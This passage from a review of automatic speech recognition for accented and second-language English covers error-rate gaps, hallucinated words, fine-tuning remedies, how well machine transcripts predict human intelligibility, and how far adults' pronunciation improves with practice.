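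The relative gap can also make a bad recogniser look fair. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine recognisers on about 43,000 recordings. An older one, Wav2Vec2, had error rates of 26.3% for white Americans and 41.6% for Black Americans, a relative gap of 58%. The newer Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had rates of 2.8% and 8.5%, a relative gap of about 200%, but almost all Black speakers would prefer it because it makes far fewer errors on their speech. Ginjala and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing both absolute and relative figures.

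Roll and Graham's own headline figures are larger, rising from 244% for the tiny version to 504% for the medium one. They seem to be averages across different collections of recordings, since averaging the published rates gives nearly the same numbers. For Whisper, those averages compare native speakers who are all reading prepared text with L2 speakers who include learners in formal assessments and on a practice website, so part of the gap must reflect the difference in task.

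### Which speakers fare worst

McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, compared five recognisers on L2-ARCTIC, the collection whose annotators tagged departures from American English. He chose 100 sentences made up of common words, each read by 24 L2 speakers, and added four American speakers for comparison. McGuire used the match error rate, which resembles WER but can't exceed 100%, because added words also count in the denominator:

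match error rate = errors ÷ (errors + correct words)

| First language | Best of the five recognisers | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|
| US English | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Hindi | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Korean | 3.3% | 6.1% |
| Spanish | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| Arabic | 4.7% | 8.2% |
| Chinese | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Vietnamese | 12.1% | 16.5% |

The Hindi speakers often use a *t*-like sound for *th*, yet the recognisers got at least 96% of their words right. A learner who says "tink" for "think" may therefore have little trouble with a good recogniser, at least in a full sentence.

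Each first-language group had only four speakers, so one person could shift the result considerably. The two Vietnamese men had an average error rate of 18.1%, compared with 10.5% for the two women. The ranking of the recognisers also depended on the task. RevAI had the highest error rate on the read sentences but the lowest, 6.3%, when the speakers told a story in their own words.

The gap can be far wider in other languages. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, tested nine company systems and three of their own on Dutch. All twelve did significantly worse on non-native speakers from the Netherlands than on native ones, and the largest difference was 41.4 percentage points. By comparison, the largest difference was 16.1 points between age groups and 11.7 between men and women. The adult learners were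 at A1 to B1, the lower half of the CEFR scale, so their speech probably differed from native speech in much more than accent. In Flanders, where learners had similar levels, the gaps were smaller. Updates to the company systems didn't always improve recognition or narrow the gaps.

The problem persists in English, according to results from November 2026. In *CARB* (2026), error rates were roughly twice as high for heavily accented speech as for native speech, ranging from 1.4 to 2.3 times as high depending on the recogniser. The recognisers did worst on speakers of Japanese, Sino-Tibetan and Niger-Congo languages. In *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), every open model tested did substantially worse on recordings of 57 people than on a standard set of audiobooks. But the audiobook results came from the models' makers and involved different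 texts and recording conditions, so the accent may account for only part of the difference.

### Words that nobody said

Most recogniser errors replace a spoken word with a similar one. Recognisers can also add words that the speaker never said, which researchers call hallucination. Ginjala and colleagues measured this on 511 Indian-accented recordings from Common Voice, a collection in which volunteers read sentences aloud online. They compared three sizes of Whisper:

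| Version of Whisper | Word error rate | Added words | Words replaced or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 17.6% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Medium | 13.2% | 1.5% | 11.7% |
| Large-v3 | 19.0% | 9.6% | 9.4% |

The largest version replaced or dropped the fewest words, but added so many that it made the most errors overall. Of the 495 added words, 43% came from loops, such as one transcript that repeated "the 1st day of" again and again. Another 48% were mostly small grammatical words that completed a phrase. The remaining 9% changed the meaning, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens".

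A single loop can add dozens of words, so a few recordings may account for much of the total. McGuire tested the same version of Whisper on Hindi speakers and found an error rate of only 2.1%. Those speakers recorded easier sentences in a laboratory, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an Indian accent alone doesn't cause the problem. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted a silence three-quarters as long as the recording, Whisper's error rate for Indian accents fell from 19.2% to 14.5%, while the rate for accents from England rose from 7.7% to 30.4%. This is worrying for a coach because learners often pause.

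Qwen3-ASR-1.7B did much better on the same collection, with error rates from 4.4% for Australian accents to 8.0% for African ones, compared with 3.6% to 19.0% for Whisper large-v3. But moderate background noise raised its error rate for Indian accents from 7.8% to 11.3%, though it did not raise the rate for Canadian accents. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a test of recognisers for voice banking in Britain, found that the same model had an error rate of 22.2% on Scottish speech when it processed the audio in chunks. A good result on clean, complete recordings may therefore not carry over to an app that transcribes speech live in noisy places.

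A speech recogniser can misidentify the language being spoken. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (Feng, Tan and Pilanci, 2026) describes recognisers that frequently transcribe Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, as Bahasa or Tamil. Such a transcript is useless for assessing the speaker's pronunciation.

### Why recognisers make these errors

The most obvious cause is the training data. Developers need recordings with accurate transcripts, and McGuire notes that these are harder and more expensive to get for accented speech. Even multilingual recognisers are usually trained on native speakers of each language. The Dutch results fit this explanation, because ordinary training data includes men and women from many regions but far fewer learners, who had the largest gap.

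Some errors are linked to particular sounds. Many people in the Pacific Northwest pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, while others use two different vowels. Scott and colleagues found that these distinct vowels were among the features most closely associated with errors, especially for African American speakers. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) found that several recognisers' internal representations of non-native speech remained clearly separate from those of native speech.

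A speaker's first language is nevertheless a crude guide to how accurately a recogniser will transcribe their English. Roll and Graham report an error rate of about 10% for speakers of tonal languages, such as Mandarin and Vietnamese, against about 5.5% for speakers of languages that use stress. But *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (Swain, Maji and colleagues, 2025) found no clear relationship between error rates and how closely a speaker's first language resembles English. Error rates for Italian and Romanian speakers differed by nearly 20 points, although the two languages are closely related.

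How much a recogniser compresses sound may also affect how well it handles accents. Many newer systems convert the recording into a sequence of numbers, shorten that sequence, which can discard small differences in sound, and pass it to a large language model that produces the text. Ginjala and colleagues compared three such systems of roughly similar size by dividing the error rate for the worst-served accent by the rate for the best-served one. The ratio was 1.8 for Qwen3-ASR, which compresses the sound least, 2.0 for Canary-Qwen, and 3.3 for Granite-Speech, which compresses it most. Compression is a plausible explanation, but a comparison of three systems with different training data can't establish it, and Granite had a smaller ratio than Qwen when the researchers compared ethnic groups instead of accents.

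Speech recognisers also make errors because they predict words from their neighbours. This can help an accented speaker by turning "tink" into "think", but it can also replace an unusual phrase with a common one. Ginjala and colleagues did not find that large language models widened racial gaps, although they had expected the models to increase errors for minority speakers because they learn mainly from standard written English. On Indian accents, the systems built on these models added far fewer extra words than Whisper large-v3.

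Other differences can hide an effect of accent or be mistaken for one. On Common Voice, Roll and Graham found nearly identical results for native and L2 speakers with most of the models they tested, perhaps because differences between volunteers' microphones and rooms outweighed those between accents. In another collection, where everyone read the same prompts, Whisper large-v3 had a higher error rate for people whose first language was English (8.2%) than for Mandarin speakers (3.8%). Ginjala and colleagues attribute this to the large share of Black and Native American speakers in the English group.

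Speaking style and proficiency also affect accuracy. *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR*, an earlier study by Graham and Roll, found that Whisper did better on read speech than on conversation, and that its accuracy was related to L2 speakers' proficiency. Individuals can differ as much as groups do. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, recorded thirteen young British men in conversation and found error rates from 3% to 32%. The man with the highest rate spoke fast, articulated loosely and often broke off in the middle of words. Wormald and Harrington attribute much of his error rate to these habits, but think a regional accent explains the high rate of another speaker, from Bradford.

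Real mispronunciations must also account for some of the gap between native and L2 speakers. When people read aloud, researchers usually compare the recogniser's transcript with the text on the page, so if a learner says "live" for "leave" and the recogniser writes "live", that counts as a recognition error.

### What reduces the gap

The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing recogniser further on the kind of speech it transcribes badly. Swain and colleagues tried this with recorded conversations between people with 26 different English accents. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces the average error over all the training recordings, so a system can do well on paper while neglecting a small group. The researchers added a method called Group-DRO, which looks only at the group with the worst results:

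Group-DRO loss = the highest average loss of any accent group

The loss is a number that training tries to reduce, and it is larger when the recogniser's output is further from the correct text. Suppose that 90 recordings in one accent have an average loss of 0.2 and ten in another have an average of 1.2. The overall average is only 0.3, but the Group-DRO loss is 1.2, so reducing it requires progress on the second accent. Swain and colleagues combined this with ordinary training and two smaller terms, one that discourages overconfident outputs and one that favours patterns that hold across groups. These are the results for the large version of Whisper:

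| Training | Word error rate | Gap between best and worst accent |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 58.3% | 114.0 points |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.7% | 30.1 points |
| Combined method | 24.1% | 30.8 points |

The first gap can exceed 100 points because added words can push an error rate above 100%. Swain and colleagues correctly report a 58.7% relative improvement over the original Whisper, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 31.6 points of the 34.2-point drop in error rate. Their relative improvement over ordinary fine-tuning was 9.7%, and the gap between accents didn't shrink further. The gap did shrink with the medium version, from 47.6 to 35.3 points, but it grew with the three smallest versions. The results mainly support collecting accented speech and training on it. The fairness terms improve overall accuracy but don't reliably help the worst-served accent.

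Developers can also train a separate adapter for each accent or region. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a network behaves while the original weights stay fixed. In *Beyond WER*, Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026) of the language-learning company Stimuler trained adapters for learners in India, Indonesia and Latin America. Each adapter was trained on 9,000 recordings in about six hours on one graphics processor. Error rates fell from 11.0% to 6.0% for India, from 13.2% to 7.4% for Indonesia, and from 16.8% to 10.0% for Latin America. All three were lower than the error rates of the commercial recogniser in the comparison.

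These gains are probably somewhat inflated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the transcripts treated as correct in both training and testing, and humans checked only 250 recordings per region, so the adapters may partly have learned to transcribe as Gemini does. The recordings also came from Stimuler's own app, and Husain and colleagues didn't test how much of the improvement came from learning the accents rather than what the app's users talk about and how their recordings sound.

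A coach could still make good use of the system's format, which produces one transcript of what the learner said, including hesitations, and another with the errors corrected. If a learner pronounced "leave" as "live", the first would ideally contain "live" and the second "leave", and the coach could use the difference to decide what to teach. Fine-tuning also made the system much better at keeping words such as "um", which most recognisers leave out but a coach that works on fluency needs. In India it kept 77% of them, up from 5%.

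Gains elsewhere are smaller. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, fine-tuning reduced the spread between British accent groups from 2.3 to 1.5 points for one recogniser and from 2.7 to 1.7 for another. The second recogniser's overall error rate barely changed. Recognisers can also assign speech to the wrong language, so Feng and colleagues propose adding a small component that identifies the language before transcription starts. It was right 97% to 98% of the time in their main tests, even with little training data.

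Public rankings can also encourage developers to work on neglected accents. In November, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) announced the addition of two such accents. Developers who want to rank highly on the leaderboard now have a reason to recognise Egyptian and Nigerian speakers well.

### Is misrecognition a form of disrespect?

Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, argue that these errors can wrong people as well as inconvenience them. They accept that classifying sounds, which every recogniser has to do, is morally neutral. It becomes wrongful discrimination, in their view, when the errors fall persistently on groups that already face prejudice about how they speak. An accent is hard to change and often part of a person's identity, so the speaker can't reasonably avoid the harm. A system that works well for everyone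 else treats these people's speech as less worth accommodating, even if nobody intended that.

Part of the harm is lost time, which Choi and Choi call "temporal taxation". Two people may both order a pizza by voice, but one takes thirty seconds and the other three minutes. Choi and Choi estimate that a speaker of African American English could lose two or three minutes in a five-minute customer service call. That figure assumes that each error takes 10 to 15 seconds to fix, and nobody has measured it. Their point about time is still a good one, because an error rate doesn't show how often people had to repeat themselves.

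Choi and Choi argue in effect that the disrespect lies in what people decide: whose voices to collect, whether to publish accuracy gaps, and who has to adapt. This is a convincing reply to the objection that software can't respect or disrespect anyone and that some speech is simply harder to transcribe, but it means that an error rate alone can't prove disrespect. A company that knows its coach fails Vietnamese speakers and sells it to them without a warning is a much clearer case than one with the same error rate that discloses the problem and is collecting Vietnamese speech. Choi and Choi sometimes infer disrespect too quickly from a persistent gap.

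Learners who use a pronunciation coach have asked for correction, so it isn't disrespectful to tell them that they said "live" instead of "leave". But telling them that a good "leave" was wrong wastes practice time they have often paid for, and this happens mainly to people whose accents the developer neglected. A company could measure the problem by counting how many attempts speakers of each first language need to pass a sentence that listeners already understand.

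### When the recogniser is the judge

Small differences in error rates add up when a coach passes only perfect transcripts. Suppose a learner reads "I think they want to leave here", and all seven words have to come out right. At the 0.9% error rate that Whisper's large version had for native speakers in the Speech Accent Archive, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.991⁷ ≈ 6%

At the L2 rate of 4.2%, it is

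1 − 0.958⁷ ≈ 26%

The calculation treats errors as independent, but they cluster, so fewer sentences would fail than it predicts. Some of the failures would also reflect real mispronunciations. Even so, a learner with a less familiar accent could see several times as many words marked red as a native speaker who spoke no more carefully.

Exercises with single words, such as the "leave" and "live" drills that many coaches use, are riskier still. In *CARB*, error rates for one-word answers ranged from 34% to 68%, probably because the recognisers had no surrounding words for context. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg likewise found that all twelve systems had higher error rates on Dutch sentences of fewer than five words.

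A developer can reduce such errors by giving the recogniser context, such as the question the learner is answering. In *CARB* this lowered the overall error rate but made all the models more likely to output the expected answer when the speaker had said something else. The coach would then reject fewer good pronunciations of "leave" but miss more learners who say "live" instead. Comparing phonemes instead of words doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) tested two models that output phonemes, and in one American dataset both had their highest error rates for non-native speakers from Asia and Latin America. Using an audio language model for the scoring doesn't necessarily solve it either. Schlosser (2026), in *Accent bias*, reports that models from Google and OpenAI scored Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower than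 American and British speakers reading the same script.

A pronunciation coach usually marks a word in red whether the learner mispronounced it or the recogniser misrecognised it. A nurse from Delhi who sees "think" in red three times can't tell which happened, and may spend the evening practising a word that patients in Cork would have understood the first time.

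## Whether a machine can tell if people would understand a learner

Even a recogniser that identified every sound correctly wouldn't necessarily show whether people understand a learner. That depends on the listeners, and no company can have a panel of them judge every practice session. A coach that aims at intelligibility therefore needs software that predicts what listeners would understand from a recording.

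### Treating a correct transcript as proof

The simplest predictor is an ordinary speech recogniser. If it types the words the learner was supposed to say, the coach assumes that people would have understood them:

estimated intelligibility = words the recogniser gets right ÷ words in the text

Researchers score human transcriptions in the same way, and the method doesn't require anyone to decide how a *th* should sound. But it works only if recognisers and listeners get the same words wrong.

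Suppose a learner says "I tink they want to live here", meaning "I think they want to leave here". A recogniser may transcribe this as "I drink they want to leave here", while a patient in Cork writes "I think they want to live here". Each transcript contains six of the seven intended words, so both give an intelligibility score of 86%. But the recogniser got "think" wrong, which the patient understood, and used context to get "leave" right, which the patient misunderstood. The coach's overall score therefore matches the patient's, but the learner will practise "think" instead of "leave".

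Better recognisers miss fewer words that people understand, but they may also hide more of the errors that make speech hard to follow. The best recogniser in McGuire's test reached 98% accuracy with Hindi speakers. At that rate, about 87% of seven-word sentences would get full marks (0.98⁷, if errors are independent), however hard listeners had to work to understand them.

Like WER, the formula counts every word equally. Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson (2025), in *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments*, criticise this in research on speech disorders, where listeners often understand the meaning even when a recogniser gets words wrong. They explore measures that compare sound and meaning instead of exact words. A measure of meaning could treat "live" for "leave" as a serious error, but only if the recogniser typed "live".

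### People and recognisers on the same recordings

*Assessment of L2 intelligibility* (Inceoglu, Chen and Lim, 2022) compared Google Assistant's transcriptions of learners' speech with those of twelve native English listeners. Four Taiwanese students with lower-intermediate English read 48 single words and 24 short sentences into their phones as homework. The words tested two vowel contrasts, including the one between "leave" and "live". The listeners transcribed the same recordings after hearing them once.

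Google recognised 40.8% of the single words on average, and the listeners 38.6%. In sentences, Google got 75.5% of the words right and the listeners 83.9%. The results for individual students look less alike (the percentages for student 2 are worked out from the averages):

| Student | Single words Google recognised | Single words listeners recognised | Correlation, single words | Correlation, sentences |
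|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 36.5% | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 45.8% | 37.0% | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.56 |
| 3 | 36.2% | 40.8% | 0.38 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| 4 | 33.3% | 40.2% | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |

Inceoglu and colleagues point out that Google's scores rank the four students in almost the reverse order of the listeners' scores. This is weak evidence of disagreement, because the listeners' scores all lie within about four percentage points, or two words out of 48. The correlations are better evidence, because they show whether Google did well on the same items as the listeners. In each task, they were significant for only two students.

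The listeners also disagreed with one another. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, most pairs of listeners scored between 0.41 and 0.60, a moderate level. No listener scored above 0.40 with Google.

Google recognised 13 words that none of the listeners did. The paper also says that all twelve listeners recognised 33 words that Google missed, but this is probably an error. Given the paper's other counts, it would mean that Google recognised only 7 of the 40 words that every listener recognised, but 13 of the 17 that none did. Yet the paper reports that Google did better on words that more listeners recognised. The 33 were more likely words that Google and all the listeners missed.

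Such disagreements can waste a learner's time. One student needed seven attempts at a sentence ending in "vote", which Google had typed as "boat", "vault" and "road". The listeners got 86.0% of the words right in another student's sentences, while Google got 70.7%. That student didn't plan to keep using the software, "because sometimes ASR failed to recognize my speech".

Speech recognition may work better for more proficient speakers. Inceoglu and colleagues describe a 2020 study of ten Mandarin speakers in the United States, in which Google recognised 91.0% of the words and listeners 89.0%, and their scores were correlated. In a similar study from 2000, a popular dictation program recognised about a quarter fewer of second-language speakers' words than listeners did.

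*Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026) suggests that a recogniser can do worse with one accent even when people don't find those speakers harder to understand. The researchers ran three sets of recordings through Apple's Siri and Google Assistant. Two sets, of 12 and 60 recordings, covered Chinese, Indian, Spanish and South African English, and the third had 40 TOEFL responses from Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Spanish speakers. The assistants' accuracy varied with the speakers' first language. Five human experts transcribed the TOEFL responses, and their accuracy showed no such bias.

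A coach built on either assistant could therefore mark some groups down for comprehension problems that these experts didn't have. But experts are probably better than most people at following L2 speech, and forty responses are too few to rule out small differences between four groups. Patients in Cork might well find some accents harder to understand than others.

People and recognisers also use context differently. Chen, Kwong and Creel compared Whisper with 75 human transcribers on 300 sentences in *Accented sentence and word recognition* (2024). Half of the 20 speakers had US accents and half Mexican Spanish accents. A third of the sentences ended predictably, as in "The farmer milked the cows", and the others less so, as in "The farmer milked the nose". They also cut out the last words and tested them alone.

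People recognized the isolated words better than Whisper did. A sentence helped people only when it made the last word predictable, but any sentence, even a strange one, helped Whisper somewhat. A coach built on Whisper may therefore be too strict when a learner practices "leave" alone and too lenient when the word is in a sentence. For example, "I think they want to … here" gives a person little reason to expect "leave" rather than "live", but it might still help Whisper.

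In a 2026 study of non-native Arabic, Issa found that Whisper had a word error rate of 66%, close to the 67% average for ten human listeners. Whisper transcribed Arabic's emphatic and guttural sounds poorly. Recordings that people rated as more intelligible had lower error rates, which gives some support for using transcription to measure intelligibility. But stronger accents also went with higher error rates, while ratings of comprehensibility, or how easy the speech was to understand, did not significantly predict them. A coach that relied on these transcripts might track accent more closely than comprehensibility.

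The matching averages don't show that Whisper and the listeners missed the same words. If the error rates are treated as shares of words missed, and the two sets of errors were unrelated, Whisper and a typical listener would still both miss 44% of the words (0.66 × 0.67) and both get 11% right (0.34 × 0.33). They would therefore agree on 55% of the words by chance.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

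Researchers can check whether people and recognisers make the same mistakes by comparing their transcripts. Kim, Chernyak and colleagues did this with four recognisers in *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, using L2 speech mixed with noise. Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners, but its transcripts differed substantially from theirs, especially in heavier noise.

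*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared speech recognisers with British listeners in noise. According to the University of Zurich, people were more likely to write down fragments of a sentence, while Whisper was more likely to fill the gaps with completely wrong information. The fragments are much more useful to a learner because the gaps show where understanding failed, whereas invented words may sound nothing like what the learner said.

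Whisper also differs from human listeners in how it responds to timing. In *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing*, a 2026 study of synthetic speech, Whisper's error rates did not follow human listeners' results when the speaking rate changed. The researchers warn against using a recogniser as a substitute for listeners. *I Know You're Listening* (2025) tested Whisper on 72 synthetic phrases, some with vowels like the one in "leave", and found that it did not use the length of sounds as L2 listeners did. If this holds for real learners, a coach built on Whisper might give no credit to someone who made "leave" clear to international colleagues by lengthening its vowel.

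### Learning from a listener's repetitions

Developers can also train software on listeners' responses. Geng, Saito and Minematsu (2025), in *A Perception-Based L2 Speech Intelligibility Indicator*, used shadowing, in which a listener repeats speech aloud while still hearing it. Listeners who lose track tend to stumble or mumble, so developers can locate the trouble without having a phonetician label any sounds.

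The researchers had recordings of 225 Japanese learners reading English aloud, and one American man who repeated them. The method works as follows:

1. The American listens to a learner's sentence and repeats it with as little delay as possible, without seeing the text.
2. He listens again and repeats it while reading the text, so he now knows what the learner meant to say.
3. Software lines up the two repetitions, stretching them in time where necessary, and measures how much they differ at each moment. A difference above a cutoff counts as a breakdown in listening.
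4. The software lines up the second repetition with the learner's recording and transfers the breakdown marks to the learner's speech.
5. A neural network trains on the marked recordings. It learns to turn the learner's speech into the American's first repetition, stumbles included, and to predict where the breakdowns occur.
6. The trained network predicts breakdowns in a new recording, with no need for the American.

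The training combines the two tasks in one quantity that the network tries to reduce:

total loss = 10 × (breakdown loss before conversion + breakdown loss after conversion) + conversion loss

The conversion task helps because the stumbles are audible in the American's voice but not in the learner's, which may be accented but fluent. *Simulating Native Speaker Shadowing for Nonnative Speech Assessment with Latent Speech Representations* (2024) had already trained a network to imitate such repetitions. The newer method also predicts breakdowns.

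In principle, this could separate the two errors in the example sentence. If the American thinks the learner meant "live", he will say "live" the first time and "leave" when he reads the text. That mismatch can reveal the vowel problem even though he never hesitated. If he understands "tink", he will probably say "think" both times. But people can echo a sound without understanding it, and a difference of one vowel may be too small to pass the cutoff.

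The results so far are modest. On 300 test recordings, the network found the marked words with an F1 of 30.3%, compared with 28.0% for an older recogniser trained on audiobooks. About seven in ten of the words the network flagged were false alarms.

Geng and colleagues then had people hold down a button whenever they couldn't make out the words. They asked the same American, four years after his repetitions, as well as a Japanese learner of English and six L2 speakers with other first languages. The table gives the share of flagged words that these listeners also marked:

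| Source of the flags | The American | The Japanese learner | The six other L2 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American's actual repetitions | 45.9% | 40.6% | 31.5% |
| Network trained on his repetitions | 43.2% | 28.1% | 31.7% |
| Recogniser | 40.5% | 32.8% | 37.6% |

The network beat the recogniser by less than three points for the American and did worse for everyone else. It had learned only roughly how one man listens. Even when his own repetitions were used to flag words, he didn't mark most of those words four years later, so one person's reactions may be too unstable to train on. Geng and colleagues suggest using the method for personalised feedback, which would make sense if the learner were going to talk to that particular listener. They also plan to include more varied raters, which a general measure of intelligibility would need.

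### Predicting comprehensibility ratings

In *Automated assessment of second language comprehensibility*, Saito, Macmillan and colleagues (2022) trained a much simpler model on listeners' ratings. Ten American listeners, none of whom had studied linguistics, heard 90 Japanese speakers and ten native speakers describe pictures in English. They rated each speaker from 1 (difficult to understand) to 9 (easy to understand).

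The software needed no transcript. It measured how fast people spoke, how often they paused, and how much their pitch and loudness varied. It also measured how distinctly their sounds matched particular phonemes, and how far their overall pattern of sounds was from that of the ten native speakers. A regression combined the six measurements:

score = −15.37 + 0.52 × syllables per second − 3.92 × pauses per second + 19.43 × distinctness + 0.26 ÷ distance from native speakers − 0.006 × pitch variation + 1.14 × loudness variation

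Distance from the native speakers was the strongest predictor. Reducing it from the average of 0.066 to 0.050 would raise a speaker's score by about 1.3 points on the nine-point scale. Making one fewer pause every ten seconds would add only 0.4 points.

The predictions correlated at 0.82 with the listeners' average ratings. The researchers then applied the same formula to 40 more Japanese speakers and five native speakers, and five listeners in London rated the same speakers. The correlation was 0.83 for picture descriptions and 0.81 for interview answers. This is a much better test than Geng and colleagues' because the speakers and listeners were new and the speech was unscripted.

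Saito and colleagues compare the first result with the average correlation between two listeners, 0.76, which makes the model look better than a person. But they correlated the model's scores with an average of ten people, and averaging removes much of the individual variation in ratings. If two listeners typically correlate at *r* and are equally reliable, one listener's expected correlation with the average of *k* others is

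r × √k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

With *r* at 0.76 and *k* at 9, this gives 0.86. The model therefore does slightly worse than a typical listener would, but that is still impressive for six measurements.

The model was trained on native listeners' ratings of Japanese speakers, so its formula may not work for other speakers. Saito and colleagues cite research in which listeners relied on individual sounds when rating Chinese speakers but on intonation when rating Hindi speakers. The formula could also penalise a harmless accent, because it gives a lot of weight to how far a person's speech differs from that of ten native speakers recruited in Vancouver. In the test with new speakers, the model scored some native speakers as low as 5, although the human listeners gave them 9.

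The software would also miss a learner saying "live" instead of "leave". It has no text to check the word against, a clearly spoken "live" counts as distinct speech, and the ratings used to train it can fail to reflect the same error.

### Predicting intelligibility from sounds and prosody

Mispronounced sounds may explain only a small part of why listeners don't understand a speaker. Geng and colleagues cite an analysis of an English speaking test in which obvious mispronunciations accounted for only 16% of the words that listeners couldn't understand. In a 2023 paper, *Assessment of Non-Native Speech Intelligibility using Wav2vec2-based Mispronunciation Detection*, Shekar, Yang and colleagues also looked at prosody, which includes stress, rhythm and intonation. They used 76 classroom recordings of 54 international teaching assistants at North American universities. Fifteen trained linguists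 rated how intelligible and how accented the speakers were.

The researchers tried to predict the intelligibility scores from several sources. One was a network that scores pronunciation and fluency, trained on the same Mandarin speakers' recordings as many other scorers. Another counted phoneme errors. Human annotators supplied measurements of speaking rate, word stress and silent pauses. These are the results of a linear regression on recordings that Whisper had transcribed:

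| Information in the model | Variation in intelligibility explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Automatic pronunciation scores | 4% |
| Automatic scores and phoneme errors | 17% |
| Automatic scores and human measurements of prosody | 47% |
| All three | 58% |

Prosody appears to matter most, but some of the difference could come from the recordings, because the models did not all use the same speakers. More flexible models explained almost 100% of the variation, even with the information that explained only 4% in the linear model. Human judgments are never that predictable. The paper describes no test on speakers outside the training data, so the models had probably memorised the ratings. The results don't support Shekar and colleagues' conclusion that software can assess intelligibility reliably.

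A coach also couldn't use the best of these models without human annotators, because people made the prosody measurements. Software can easily measure how much a learner's pitch varies, but it has more trouble judging whether the learner stressed the right word. *A Survey of Automated Presentation Coaching* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 systems for coaching speech or presentations, only one of which dealt with word stress.

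### What a valid measure would have to show

A developer who says that a coach measures intelligibility should show that its scores agree with several groups of listeners. The American's repetitions show that a measure can easily improve for one person and get worse for others. The developer could have each group transcribe the same recordings and report how well the software predicts that group's errors, word by word. Agreement between listeners within a group would be a sensible benchmark.

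The test also has to use speakers who weren't in the training data, and some of them should speak spontaneously. Spontaneous speech is harder to check because there is no script, so researchers would have to play the recording back to the learner soon afterwards and ask what they meant by each sentence.

Finally, the measure has to work equally well for each L1, which Liang and colleagues list as an open problem. It isn't enough for speakers who are equally easy to understand to get the same average score, because software could achieve that by giving everybody 80%. The developer also has to check what share of the listeners' errors the software finds in each group. Suppose listeners miss 50 words from Hindi speakers and 50 from Vietnamese speakers, and the software finds 40 of the first 50 but only 10 of the second. It has found half of the missed words overall, but Vietnamese speakers who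 relied on it wouldn't learn about four out of five of theirs.

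## How far practice with automated feedback changes speech

An automated coach is useless if practice doesn't change how the learner speaks, even if it predicts exactly which words listeners will miss. If hardly any adults can acquire a native standard accent, the case for teaching them toward one is much weaker. Teaching learners to be easily understood makes sense only if practice makes them easier to understand, which is harder to show than an improvement in single sounds.

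### How many adults come to sound native

The best evidence comes from immigrants, who have usually had far more practice than an app could give. Flege and Wayand (2019) describe a 1998 study of Spanish speakers in the United States who said 60 English words beginning with *t*. English speakers wait slightly longer than Spanish speakers between releasing a *t* and starting to voice the vowel. The average delay was within the range of 20 native English speakers for all 12 people who had arrived early in life, and for 11 of the 29 (38%) who had arrived later.

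That is a respectable share, but for only one consonant. Suppose that passing for a native speaker takes five such features, and that 38% of late arrivals master each one. If the features were independent, the share who mastered all five would be

0.38⁵ ≈ 0.8%

People who master one feature are probably more likely to master another, so the true share would be higher. Hartshorn nevertheless cites similar estimates, between one adult in 1,000 and one in 100.

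One study tested 195 Spanish speakers who thought they might pass for native speakers of Swedish. They had started learning the language at ages ranging from under one to 47. Swedish listeners accepted most of those who had started by about age 12 as native, but only a small minority of those who had started later. The success rate among adult learners in general is presumably lower still, since few of them would have volunteered for such a study.

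The researchers then gave a set of ten demanding language tests to 41 of the people whom listeners had taken for native speakers. None of the late starters performed within the native range. When researchers later measured how such speakers produced and heard *p*, *t* and *k*, no late starter was native-like in both.

A few of the late starters could convince an audience, which is all an actor has to do. But a coach that measures acoustic distance from native speech might keep correcting them for differences no listener noticed.

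The best evidence that adults can acquire a native-like accent comes from exceptional learners. In a study of 20 French speakers living in Spain, those who had started Spanish later generally had stronger accents, but one late starter reached a native-like level. The linguist Niclas Abrahamsson reports that adults who reach this level always have above-average aptitude for languages, so a developer can't promise the same results to everyone else.

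Researchers disagree about why age matters. Some think a critical period for learning sounds closes in childhood, while others think children do better mainly because they hear more of the language and hear it spoken better. If the second group is right, adults might get further with much more exposure, but a few minutes a day with an app would be far too little to match what children hear growing up among native speakers.

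### What practice with a recogniser improves

Adults can still improve a great deal without sounding native. Amrate and Tsai, in *Computer-assisted pronunciation training*, cite a meta-analysis of 15 studies in which some learners of English practised with a speech recogniser and others did not. It expressed the difference between the groups as Hedges's *g*:

g = J × (average of recogniser group − average of comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

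*J* shrinks the result slightly when a study is small. For a study with 26 learners, it is 0.97. The overall effect was 0.69, so if test scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the learners with a recogniser would finish about 7 points ahead. The effect varied with what people practised and how:

| Studies | Number of studies | Effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 0.69 |
| Individual sounds | 10 | 0.82 |
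| Stress, rhythm and intonation | 5 | 0.37 |
| Feedback explained the error | 8 | 0.86 |
| Feedback gave only a transcript or "right" and "wrong" | 7 | 0.50 |
| Learners practised alone | 11 | 0.44 |
| Learners practised with other learners | 5 | 0.89 |
| Practice lasted 1 to 4 weeks | 3 | 0.07 |
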